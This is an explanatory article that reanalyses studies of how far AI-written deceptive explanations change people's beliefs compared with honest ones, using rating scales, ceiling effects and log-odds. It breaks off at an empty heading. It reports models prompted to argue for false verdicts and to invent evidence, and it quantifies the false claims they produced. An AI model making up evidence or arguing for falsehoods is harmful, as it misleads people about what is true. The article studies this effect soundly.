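# Do deceptive AI explanations persuade more than honest ones, or do they only have more room to move beliefs?

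## What is compared when honest and deceptive explanations are tested

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons for almost any verdict on a factual claim. A model asked whether a news headline is true will give an answer and explain it. If asked to argue for the opposite answer, it will often do so in much the same confident tone. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure how much these explanations change what people believe, and whether AI arguments for true claims persuade more than AI arguments for false ones.

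*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reported that explanations arguing for the wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more than explanations arguing for the right one. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) brought the finding to general readers. But people usually lean towards the truth before the AI says anything, so an honest explanation has less room to move them. The larger change could therefore mean that deceptive explanations persuade better, or only that they have more room to move beliefs. How much of the reported difference would remain if both kinds of explanation had the same room?

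### The usual experiment

Most studies in this field use a before-and-after design. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical version, in which researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, let them interact with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then ask again.

Danry and colleagues used a compact before-and-after design. Participants read a statement and rated it on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). They then saw feedback from an AI, which gave some participants only a verdict and others a verdict with reasons, and could revise their rating. The slider stayed at the first rating unless they moved it, so doing nothing recorded a change of zero. Each participant rated 20 statements this way.

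The raw change is the rating after the explanation minus the rating before it, in scale points. An explanation that successfully argues against a claim produces a negative raw change. To compare explanations that argue for and against claims, researchers flip the sign for those that argue against, so that movement towards the AI's verdict is always positive.

Other studies use a conversation instead of a single explanation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated it from 0 to 100. They then sent up to ten messages to a model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated it again. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a quiz of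 ten two-choice questions while chatting with a human or AI persuader. The researchers compared their accuracy with that of 180 people who took the quiz alone. This comparison shows roughly how the group would have scored without the AI, but not how any one person would have answered.

### "Honest" and "deceptive" as directions

In all of these experiments, the researchers decide which side the AI takes. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete a sentence that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". Liu and colleagues gave each question a random tag, visible only to the persuader, that said whether to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 an answer to defend and explicitly allowed it to produce false information.

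An *honest explanation* is an AI-written argument for the correct verdict on a claim, and a *deceptive explanation* is one for the wrong verdict, written at the experimenter's request. The terms describe which verdict the explanation supports, not what the AI believed or intended.

Definitions of deception usually require more than this. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts, and a resulting belief that the model itself considers false. GPT-3 finishing a sentence someone else began would not obviously qualify. This matters less for the effect on readers, who see only the text and are poor at guessing the intent behind it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, some participants had an advisor that defended the wrong answer in each of four opening rounds, and they learned after every round that it had been wrong. On seven-point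 scales, they gave an average rating of 5.7 for the likelihood that the advisor had simply made errors and 5.9 for the likelihood that it had instructions to mislead. They knew the advisor was unreliable but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead.

The side an argument takes also doesn't settle whether its individual statements are accurate. In their first study, Costello and colleagues allowed the model to invent evidence whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. An automated fact-check found that 26.5% of its supporting claims were false when it argued for the theory, and 11.8% when it argued against it.

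The labels "honest" and "deceptive" also depend on a known right answer. Quiz questions have one, and conspiracy theories have a good approximation of one. Of the theories that participants named, the same kind of fact-check classed 91% as false and 2% as true. For the small remainder, calling either side "deceptive" is questionable.

### Starting belief, room and the ends of the scale

Lightning can strike the same place twice. Suppose a person rates this true claim at 80 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before seeing any AI output. That rating is the *starting belief*. The *room* is the distance from the starting belief to the end of the scale that the explanation pushes towards. An honest explanation has 20 points of room because it pushes this person towards 100, while a deceptive one has 80 because it pushes them towards 0.

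Real samples show the same imbalance. People who took Liu and colleagues' quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Honest persuasion could therefore have raised accuracy by at most 29.8 percentage points, while deceptive persuasion could have lowered it by up to 70.2 (own calculation).

A *ceiling effect* is a measured change that is small because the rating was already near the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 cannot rise by more than 5 points, however good the explanation. At the lower end, this is also called a floor effect. If someone already rates a false claim at 5, an honest explanation can lower that rating by at most 5 points. A small change near either end could therefore come from a weak explanation or from a strong one that had little room to change the rating.

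Unequal room is therefore a possible *confound*, a difference between two conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. Suppose the honest explanation of the lightning claim moves people up by 10 points and the deceptive one moves them down by 25. The deceptive text may well be more persuasive, but the two conditions also differ by 60 points of room, and that difference might by itself account for the 15-point gap. We can't tell from the gap alone whether it does.

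A belief can be expressed as odds instead of points on a slider. A person who gives a claim an 80% chance of being true gives it odds of 4 to 1. In general, a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are 1.39 at 80%, 0 at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. They rise to 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%, and grow without limit as the probability approaches 100%.

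The log-odds scale has no end points to limit how far a belief can move. Evidence of equal strength also moves any belief equally far on this scale, which is not true of percentage points. However, converting a slider rating of 80 into odds of 4 to 1 assumes that the rating is a probability, and a person dragging a slider towards "definitely true" may not have had an exact probability in mind.

### Three different comparisons

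The statement that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones can refer to at least three comparisons. The table illustrates them with the lightning claim and, where a second claim is needed, the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The starting beliefs of 80 and 40 are invented.

| Comparison | One explanation | The other explanation | Starting beliefs | Room |
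|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across claims | Lightning claim is true | Great Wall claim is true | 80 and 40 | 20 and 60 |
| Of directions | Lightning claim is true | Lightning claim is false | 80 and 80 | 20 and 80 |
| Of methods | Lightning claim is false, with an invented study | Lightning claim is false, with selected true facts | 80 and 80 | 80 and 80 |

The *comparison across claims* compares how much explanations raise belief in true claims with how much they raise belief in false ones. The claim, the starting belief and the room for belief to rise all change at once, as does almost anything else that distinguishes the claim about lightning from the one about the Great Wall, such as how much people have already heard about each.

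Careful designs can remove only some of this. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the advisor always opposed the participant's initial answer on the final question, so it argued for the truth when the participant had been wrong and for a falsehood when the participant had been right. When 90 students answered the full set beforehand, accuracy ranged from 19% to 88% across questions, so hard questions will appear mainly in the truth condition and easy ones mainly in the falsehood condition. The researchers' statistical models reduce this problem by adjusting for each question.

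In the *comparison of directions*, the AI argues for and against the same claim. Random assignment then makes starting beliefs equal on average, which gives a much cleaner contrast. Liu and colleagues' random tags allow this comparison, and so does the design of Costello and colleagues, who gave the model the same instructions in both conditions except for the reversed target. Random assignment cannot equalize how much room beliefs have to move in each direction, because that depends on where people start. The room is equal only for someone who begins exactly in the middle of the scale.

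When people's starting beliefs are away from the middle, honest and deceptive explanations also differ in whether they agree with those beliefs. For a person at 80, the honest explanation confirms their belief and the deceptive one challenges it. People may react to being contradicted regardless of how good the reasons are, and it is hard to predict whether that would make them easier or harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues found a slight sign of this reaction even among people who were unsure. On a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), participants in their first study rated the AI at 0.83 when it argued for their chosen theory and 0.41 when it argued against it. The researchers suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI arguing against the theory was also arguing against them.

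Switching an explanation from arguing for a true claim to arguing for a false one also changes the available evidence, since true claims generally have more and better support. That difference is a large part of what people want to know about when they ask whether the truth has an advantage, so it is not a confound.

The *comparison of methods* holds constant the claim, the direction of the argument, the starting belief and the room for that belief to move. It changes only whether the AI argues by honest or dishonest means, so unequal room cannot explain a difference in how much the two texts persuade. But it tests a different question, which is whether lying helps an AI argue for a given verdict. Both texts in the table's last row count as deceptive explanations because they argue for the wrong verdict, even though one contains no false statement.

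Costello and colleagues came close to running this comparison. In their second study, a standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, and conversations promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief by 11.9 points. In their third study, the instructions required accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points. The share of claims that were false in the promoting conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

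Some of that drop came from the model changing sides. Under the truthfulness instruction, it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it should have, and belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. Where it did argue as instructed, the effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the earlier effect. By this estimate, non-compliance rather than weaker arguments accounts for roughly three of the seven points lost (own calculation: 0.64 × 11.9 ≈ 7.6; 7.6 − 4.55 ≈ 3.1; total loss 11.9 − 4.55 ≈ 7.4). Excluding the non-compliant conversations is also imperfect, because the remaining theories probably have more true material to work with.

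The two studies also recruited participants separately, and their average age fell from 58.9 to 48.0 years. This difference is technically a confound, but it looks weak. Across all their studies, the researchers found no reliable link between age and susceptibility, and conversations arguing against the theories had only a slightly smaller effect in the third study than in the second (11.0 versus 12.9 points).

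"Honest means" is also hard to define, because true statements can create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), an evaluation of how language models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on older research into this practice, which is called paltering. Selective emphasis can mislead in this way, and the order of arguments can also affect how people interpret them. Someone arguing that lightning never strikes twice could truthfully say that most patches of open ground will go a lifetime without being hit. In Costello and colleagues' second study, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, only slightly less than the average of 11.9. However, those conversations were not assigned to be accurate, and they may have concerned theories with more truth to draw on.

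## Where beliefs started in the study that reported the advantage

The claim that deceptive explanations persuade more rests on one comparison in an experiment on news headlines by Danry and colleagues. In it, 589 US citizens recruited through Prolific, an online panel, rated 20 headlines each. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, that 289 participants saw only the AI's verdict and 300 saw a verdict with an explanation. About half of the feedback was wrong, and each person received both right and wrong feedback but learned this only at the end. The comparison of honest and deceptive explanations uses the 6,000 pairs of ratings from the 300 people who saw explanations.

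### Where the explanations came from

The researchers used GPT-3 to write the explanations. It was the most advanced language model available at the time, but it predates ChatGPT and is far weaker than current systems. They showed it 12 sample explanations from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, then had it write five explanations for each verdict on 40 headlines. They favoured texts that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words, and checked each one for accuracy and logic. After further cuts to balance the set, 28 headlines remained, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

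The honest explanations were not always good. One supported a true headline about President Biden's falling approval ratings by citing the "vice presidents job approval rating". Another gave Barack Obama's 2009 Nobel Peace Prize as the reason Anthony Fauci had not won the prize, which doesn't rule out Fauci winning it in another year. If the deceptive texts were better written, they could have changed people's beliefs more for that reason alone.

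The researchers' coding gives no sign of a large imbalance between the deceptive and honest explanations. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. By that standard, 14 of the 28 explanations in each set were valid (my count from the published list). They also found no statistical difference between the sets in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity. Still, each headline had only one deceptive and one honest explanation, so the experiment compares 28 particular pairs of GPT-3 texts.

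### The reported advantage

Danry and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by the absolute difference between each person's ratings before and after the feedback. On false headlines, the average change was 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. On true headlines, it was 0.54 and 0.94. The deceptive explanations had an advantage of 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. The published standard errors of 0.10 and 0.08 imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.09 to 0.49 and 0.24 to 0.56 (own calculation).

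Absolute change ignores direction, so a person who distrusts the AI and moves away from its verdict adds as much to the AI's score as a person it convinces. The researchers also had not preregistered this comparison (committed to it before seeing the data). Their preregistered analysis concerned the ratings themselves.

The researchers think the advantage likely comes from factors similar to those that help false news spread more widely than true news on social media, including its novelty and the fear, disgust and surprise it provokes. This fits the study's own materials poorly, because the deceptive texts did not differ from the honest ones in sentiment, and many were flat denials. For a true headline about a new election police force in Florida, the deceptive explanation was simply that the state's House had not passed or even considered such a bill. These denials all concern true headlines,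 for which the advantage was larger.

Danry and colleagues do not discuss whether deceptive explanations had an advantage because they had more room to move beliefs. They mention a ceiling effect once, as a possible reason why scores on a test of reflective thinking did not predict how people responded to the AI. They leave the effect of prior beliefs to future studies.

### Reconstructing the starting beliefs

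The researchers do not report average starting beliefs, but their other figures narrow the range considerably. The average absolute change is always at least as large as the change in the average. If a group's average rating rises from 2.0 to 2.6, its members moved by at least 0.6 points on average, and by more if some of them moved down. The starting average is therefore no further from the final average than the average absolute change.

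The table applies this rule to the four combinations of headline and explanation (own calculation). The final ratings come from the coefficients of Danry and colleagues' regression. The baseline is 1.61, for a false headline with an honest explanation. A true headline adds 2.16, a deceptive explanation adds 1.03, and the combination of the two also subtracts 2.44.

| Headlines | Explanation | Average final rating | Average absolute change | Possible starting average |
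|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Honest | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.22 to 2.00 |
| False | Deceptive | 2.64 | 0.68 | 1.96 to 3.32 |
| True | Honest | 3.77 | 0.54 | 3.23 to 4.31 |
| True | Deceptive | 2.36 | 0.94 | 1.42 to 3.30 |

If people's average starting belief in each type of headline was the same before honest and deceptive explanations, that average must lie in both ranges. This puts it between 1.96 and 2.00 for false headlines and between 3.23 and 3.30 for true ones, give or take a few hundredths for rounding.

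The ranges overlap so little because almost everyone who moved must have moved towards the AI's verdict. On false headlines, the two average changes add up to 1.07 points and the final ratings ended up 1.03 points apart, so very little of the movement can have been away from the verdict. If the starting ratings were equal, then, measuring absolute change made little difference to the reported advantage.

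### How far to trust these figures

It is reasonable to assume that average starting beliefs were equal for honest and deceptive explanations, because people first rated each headline before they saw the feedback on it, and every headline had both kinds of explanation. Chance could still separate the two averages by several hundredths of a point, so "about 2.0" and "about 3.3" are safer than the exact ranges.

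The calculation also assumes that the table of absolute changes has the wrong column labels. Its columns carry the labels "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", and here they stand for false and true headlines. There are several reasons to read them this way:

- The table's caption limits the analysis to news headlines, and in the text the researchers assign the figures of 0.29 and 0.40 to false and true headlines.
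- The columns contain 2,336 and 3,664 observations. These add up to exactly 6,000, or 20 ratings from each of the 300 people in the headline explanation group. The trivia explanation group had 311 people, who would have given 6,220 ratings.
- With eleven false and seventeen true headlines, one would expect about 2,357 and 3,643 of the 6,000 ratings, which is close to the actual split.
- Taken literally, the labels are incompatible with equal starts. Averaged over all the headlines, the final ratings after honest and deceptive explanations are 1.26 points apart, but the changes in the "news" column add up to only 1.07 (own calculation).

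Another column in the appendix, also labelled "Trivia Items", leaves more doubt. It supposedly contains belief ratings, but its values are far too low for a scale that starts at 1. They would make sense as changes towards the truth on the news headlines. If so, deceptive explanations moved people towards the AI's verdict by only 0.44 points on false headlines and 0.67 on true ones, and honest explanations moved them by 0.35 and 0.53. The advantage would shrink to 0.09 and 0.14 points, and most of the reported advantage would come from people who moved away from the AI after a deceptive explanation (own calculation).

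This reading would also mean unequal starting ratings, with false headlines at 1.96 before honest explanations and 2.20 before deceptive ones, and true headlines at 3.24 and 3.03. Another figure supports this reading. Danry and colleagues report that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after deceptive explanations than before any feedback. If that is a percentage of the scale's four-point width, the unequal starts imply a drop of about 14.5 points, and equal starts a drop of about 20 (own calculation). However, the researchers' test for that figure appears to include more ratings than the headline explanation group supplied.

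Equal starts remain the better reading for two reasons. First, random assignment should rarely produce starting averages that differ by 0.2 points with this many ratings. Second, the column shows too little variation. Signed changes must vary around their averages at least as much as their absolute values do, but the residual standard error is 0.83 in this column and about 0.95 for the absolute changes, so the two cannot describe the same set of changes in the same units. Even so, the published tables do not fully agree with one another.

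These estimates use only the published averages. Under both readings, the average first rating was within about 0.3 points of the midpoint of 3 for true headlines, and at least 0.8 points below it for false headlines. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues share the participants' individual ratings in a public repository, *deceptive-ai*, and averaging the first ratings in each condition would show which reading is correct.

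### More room, but not where the advantage was largest

At the start of this experiment, people were close to undecided about the true headlines and doubted most of the false ones.

The midpoints of the two ranges are starting beliefs of 1.98 for false headlines and 3.27 for true ones. On a false headline, an honest explanation had 0.98 points of room to move beliefs and a deceptive one had 3.02. On a true headline, the honest explanation had 1.73 points and the deceptive one had 2.27 (own calculation). Deceptive explanations had about three times as much room as honest ones on false headlines, but only 1.3 times as much on true ones.

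If unequal room were the whole story, the deceptive advantage should be much larger on false headlines. It was slightly smaller in points, at 0.29 against 0.40. In relative terms there was no difference, since deceptive explanations produced about 1.74 times as much change as honest ones on both types of headline. Room could plausibly explain the advantage on false headlines. It is a less obvious explanation for true headlines, where both sides had a good deal of it. (As a share of room, the same changes favour honest explanations on false headlines and deceptive ones on true headlines.)

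An average can also hide how many people started at the end of the scale. A starting average of 2 could mean that nearly everyone chose "probably false", or that many people chose "definitely false" and a minority believed the headline. In the second case, an honest explanation could not have lowered belief any further for a large part of the sample.

One group saw only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", with no reasons. Its final ratings of false headlines averaged 1.68 after a correct verdict and 2.39 after an incorrect one. Its final ratings of true headlines averaged 3.62 after a correct verdict and 2.61 after an incorrect one. Because assignment was random, this group probably started where the explanation group did. If so, correct verdicts moved its ratings by 0.30 points on false headlines and 0.35 on true ones, and incorrect verdicts moved them by 0.41 on false headlines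 and 0.66 on true ones (own calculation).

Wrong verdicts given without any explanation therefore had an advantage of about 0.11 points on false headlines and 0.31 on true ones. These gaps are rough, because an error of 0.05 in the starting belief changes each of them by 0.1. But they suggest that much of the reported advantage on true headlines, and some of it on false ones, doesn't come from novel or emotional wording or anything else about how the explanations were written. It might come from unequal room to move beliefs, from wrong verdicts more often contradicting what people already think and so giving them a reason to reconsider, or from both.

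### How people usually rate news

The pattern of starting beliefs is common in research on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which people rated the accuracy of true and false news without help. The articles provided 303 separate estimates from 194,438 participants in 40 countries.

Pfänder and Altay used two measures. *Discernment* is the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. *Scepticism bias* is how far the average rating of true news falls below the top of the scale, minus how far the average rating of false news lies above the bottom. A positive bias means that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. To compare studies with different scales, the researchers divided both measures by the spread of the ratings, which gives a statistic called Cohen's *d*. Discernment was large,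 at 1.12, and scepticism bias was small, at 0.32.

The error on true or false news equals the room for an honest explanation to move beliefs about it. Scepticism bias is therefore the extra room that honest explanations have on true news compared with false news. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, it was 0.75 points (1.73 minus 0.98).

Suppose a true headline has an average rating of T and a false one has an average rating of F, on a scale from 1 to 5. Honest explanations can raise the true headline's rating by up to 5 − T points and lower the false one's by up to F − 1. Deceptive explanations can lower the true headline's rating by up to T − 1 points and raise the false one's by up to 5 − F. On average, a deceptive explanation therefore has T − F more points of room than an honest one (own derivation). This difference between the ratings of true and false headlines is called discernment,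 and in Danry and colleagues' experiment it is about 1.29 points.

Pfänder and Altay found positive discernment in 298 of their 303 estimates, so an experiment with equal numbers of true and false headlines will almost always give deceptive explanations more room overall to move beliefs. Scepticism bias was positive in only 203 of the estimates, so how that difference in room is split between true and false headlines varies much more from study to study.

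Danry and colleagues' participants look ordinary in discernment but unusually sceptical. The study did not report the spread of their first ratings. If it was the same as the spread of their final ratings, 1.12 points, their discernment was about 1.15 and their scepticism bias about 0.67 (own calculation). The choice of headlines may partly explain this. The false ones included reports that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that the Biden administration was begging Donald Trump for nuclear command codes, and few people would start out undecided about either.

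People might start with different beliefs about less outlandish false news. Most studies in the meta-analysis took their false headlines from fact-checking sites, which tend to pick stories that have already attracted suspicion. Three papers described studies that collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. In those studies, people were worse at telling true news from false and erred towards believing false news. Deceptive explanations of such headlines would have less of an advantage in how far they could move beliefs, and more of that advantage would come from true claims.

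Starting beliefs also depend on politics. In the meta-analysis, people showed a scepticism bias of 0.58 towards news that went against their political side, and no statistically detectable scepticism bias towards news that suited it. Many of Danry and colleagues' headlines were about Biden or Trump, so belief in the same headline could start well below the midpoint for one half of the sample and above it for the other. An explanation would then have very different amounts of room to move belief in each half.

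The assumption that people start out undecided about false claims may fit trivia better than news headlines. In a parallel experiment, Danry and colleagues had 610 other people rate statements such as "Monaco is the smallest country in the world", which is false. False trivia statements received an average rating of 2.27 after honest explanations and 3.47 after deceptive ones. If each kind of explanation moved the average towards its verdict, the average started between those two figures, a range that includes the midpoint of the scale. For false headlines, the same range is 1.61 to 2.64, which is entirely below the midpoint (own calculation). People also rated their knowledge of the false trivia lower than their knowledge of the false headlines, at an average of 2.25 out of 5 compared with 2.71. The researchers published no comparison of absolute changes for trivia, so it is unclear whether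 deceptive explanations had an advantage there too.

### An earlier study with a different answer

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2025 comparison by December 2026, or a critique arguing that its deceptive and honest explanations had unequal room to move beliefs. The closest available check is an earlier experiment by the same group, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), in which 128 people rated 14 headlines before and after reading GPT-3 explanations. Whether participants believed the explanations came from a human fact-checker or an AI made no significant difference to their accuracy.

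The researchers measured accuracy instead of absolute change, converting each rating into a percentage that rose as the rating got closer to the truth. Before seeing an explanation, people scored 62.7% on false headlines and 53.1% on true ones, so here too they were better at doubting false news than at believing true news. Honest explanations raised these scores to 79.3% and 83.9%, respectively, and deceptive ones lowered them to 25.8% and 41.7%.

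Averaged over true and false headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy by 23.7 percentage points and deceptive ones lowered it by 24.2 (own calculation). These effects were almost equal, even though accuracy could have fallen by 57.9 points and risen by only 42.1. In the 2025 experiment, deceptive explanations moved people about 1.7 times as far as honest ones did.

The results for each type of headline differ even more. In 2022, deceptive explanations had a large advantage on false headlines, with a change of 36.9 points against 16.6 for honest ones, but honest explanations had the advantage on true headlines, with 30.8 points against 11.4. In 2025, deceptive explanations had their larger advantage on true headlines. The 2022 breakdown may contain an error, however, because the smallest of the four reported test statistics, 6.12, belongs to the change of 30.8 points, and a much larger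 one, 13.32, belongs to the change of 11.4. Mislabelled true and false headlines could produce this mismatch without affecting the overall averages.

The phrase "just as convincing" is also stronger than the test supports. Danry and colleagues based it on the finding that deceptive explanations significantly reduced accuracy, but they did not test whether that reduction differed in size from the improvement that honest explanations produced.

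## How an unequal start turns equal persuasion into unequal change

An honest and a deceptive explanation of the same true claim can be equally persuasive and still change people's ratings by different amounts, for at least three reasons. Ratings cannot move past the end of the slider. Evidence of the same strength moves a confident belief less when it supports the belief than when it contradicts it. Finally, people who hear their own opinion repeated have little reason to revise it.

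### The end of the scale

Suppose five people believe the lightning claim with strengths of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, an average of 80, and that beliefs can be stronger than the slider's maximum of 100. Each explanation moves every belief 20 points towards its verdict. The deceptive one lowers them to 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, an average change of 20 points. The honest one raises them to 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, but the slider records the last two as 100. The recorded average rises only to 97, so the honest explanation seems to have changed beliefs by 17 points (own calculation).

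The ceiling also shrinks the spread of the ratings. Their standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, stays at 7.1 after the deceptive explanation but falls to 4.0 after the honest one. The ceiling affects the median less. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* found the same when it imposed a ceiling on simulated test scores. In the five-person example, the median rises by the full 20 points.

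Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated how much a ceiling on test scores can reduce a measured change. They simulated scores for 100 people before and after a medium-sized true improvement. The measured improvement was about 15% too small when 10% of the first scores were at the ceiling, 28% too small when 20% were, and 39% too small when 30% were.

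A ceiling can also make an average appear to change when it hasn't. In some simulations, Wang and Li kept the true average constant but made the second scores 50% more spread out. The ceiling capped the high scores but not the low ones, so the recorded average fell. With 10% of first scores at the ceiling, a standard test wrongly detected a change in 18% of simulations with 100 people and in 63% of those with 500. An explanation that divided readers over a widely believed true claim, without changing their average belief, could therefore look like successful deception.

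The ceiling can also hide some of the effect of deceptive explanations. Suppose a person's belief would be 115 on a longer scale, but the slider records it as 100. If a deceptive explanation lowers the belief by 20 points, to 95, the slider shows a fall of only 5. The honest explanation still does worse because it shows no change, but the gap between them is 5 points instead of 20.

All this assumes that beliefs can keep getting stronger after the slider reaches its end. Wang and Li distinguish ceilings from end points that are real values, such as drinking no alcohol. Someone who chooses "definitely true" at 95% confidence can still become surer without moving the slider, but someone with no doubt left cannot.

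### Curvature

A limit can also make changes in a belief smaller long before the belief reaches it. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, contrast a hard cut-off with a maximum that smaller values can never add up to. Their example is the speed of light, which two slower speeds can't reach when added under relativity. Probabilities behave similarly, because no finite amount of evidence turns 80% into 100%.

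Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, set out:

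log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

The last term doesn't depend on the starting belief, so equally strong evidence moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln p − ln(1 − p), and their slope with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/[p(1 − p)]. A small step in log-odds therefore changes p by about p(1 − p) times the size of the step.

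That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0475 at 95%. The same weak evidence therefore moves an undecided person about five times as far as someone who is 95% sure. *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* (Juslin, 2015) gives a similar example with stronger evidence. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability by 17 percentage points from even odds, but by only 4 points from odds of 10 to 1.

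Suppose a person is 80% sure of the lightning claim, which means odds of 4 to 1. An honest explanation with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92.3%. A deceptive explanation of equal strength divides the odds by 3, leaving 4 to 3, or 57.1%. The honest explanation raises the person's belief by 12.3 percentage points, and the deceptive one lowers it by 22.9. A consistent reasoner therefore shows a "deception advantage", with the deceptive explanation moving belief nearly twice as far, even though both explanations change the log-odds by 1.10 and neither takes the belief to the end of the scale.

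The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both directions when the belief starts to move. It then shrinks as the belief approaches 100% and grows as it approaches 50%, which makes the honest and deceptive changes unequal. Weak explanations move the belief only slightly, so the two changes stay nearly equal. For a starting belief p and a likelihood ratio r, the deceptive change divided by the honest change is (pr + 1 − p) / (p + (1 − p)r) (own derivation). The table applies this to a true claim that a person starts out 80% sure of.

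| Strength of each explanation (likelihood ratio) | Honest change, in points | Deceptive change, in points | Deceptive ÷ honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 51.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 76.2 | 3.9 |

As the evidence gets stronger, the ratio approaches 4, the ratio of the available room (80 points to 20). Curvature therefore can't create an advantage larger than 4 to 1, and the advantage is much smaller for explanations of ordinary strength.

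People may not reason this way. Juslin argues that they tend to adjust a probability by adding or averaging, because working memory makes multiplication hard. In an experiment he describes, people solved 30 medical diagnosis problems and did poorly with ordinary probabilities, even after instructions and worked examples. Those who received the same instructions but worked in log-odds, where addition is the correct method, matched Bayes' theorem perfectly.

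Someone who adds or subtracts 15 points shows no curvature. From 80, they would go to 95 or 65, and the two explanations would look equally persuasive unless a belief reached the end of the scale. The 80% example therefore shows that equal persuasion can produce unequal change, but it doesn't estimate how much of the gap in any experiment comes from curvature.

Curvature sometimes explains only a small part of the difference in belief change between a high start and one near 0.5. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far language models revise their belief in a hypothesis as evidence accumulates. One model's average belief rose by 0.050 in a domain where it started at 0.729, and by 0.181 in another where it started near 0.5. The first gain equals about 0.27 in log-odds, which would have raised a belief of 0.5 by only 0.067 (own calculation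 from the averages). Most of the difference must therefore have another source, such as stronger evidence in the second domain.

### Agreement

When people already think a claim is true, they learn from an honest explanation that the AI agrees with them. They may find the reasons excellent and still see nothing to correct in their belief.

Research on advice-taking has measured this tendency. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, asked 27 students to estimate flying distances between European capitals. After each estimate, a computer generated advice by raising or lowering the student's own answer by 5% to 75%, and the student saw it presented as advice from an earlier participant.

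When the advice was closest to their first answer, the students kept that answer about 80% of the time. They kept it much less often once the advice differed by 20% or more, and their average revision grew almost in proportion to the distance. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in various foods, gave similar results.

*Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013) found the same reluctance to revise when 59 people answered general-knowledge questions and then saw another participant's answer. If the two answers were similar, people usually kept their own, even when the other person was more confident. Influence was strongest when the answers differed moderately and weakened when they were very far apart. Someone who is almost certain of a true claim might likewise dismiss a deceptive explanation as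 absurd, which would reduce its advantage.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that studies disagree about whether people give less, more or equal weight to advice that is further from their initial opinion. Weight is the share of that distance that people move toward the advice. People can give far advice less weight than near advice and still change their opinion more in response to it, as they did in *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*.

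Suppose belief is measured from 0 ("false") to 100 ("true"), and people move a quarter of the way toward whatever the AI argues for. Someone who starts at 80 on a true statement moves up 5 points after an honest explanation and down 20 after a deceptive one (own calculation). This fourfold gap is much larger than the one from curvature, and it arises even if people take both explanations equally seriously.

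The advice studies isolate this mechanism fairly well, because a flying distance is not a probability and has no "definitely true" at the top of its scale. But they may exaggerate the mechanism's effect on beliefs about truth. Schultze and colleagues recorded students' confidence separately from their estimates and found that it rose most when the advice was closest to the student's own estimate. A truth slider combines estimate and confidence in one answer. Someone who becomes surer that a claim is true should move from "probably true" towards "definitely true", so reassurance that would leave a distance estimate unchanged could still move the slider.

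The preset slider in the MIT headline study by Danry and colleagues could have the opposite effect, because people who agreed with the AI could leave the slider where it was.

### What the mechanisms predict

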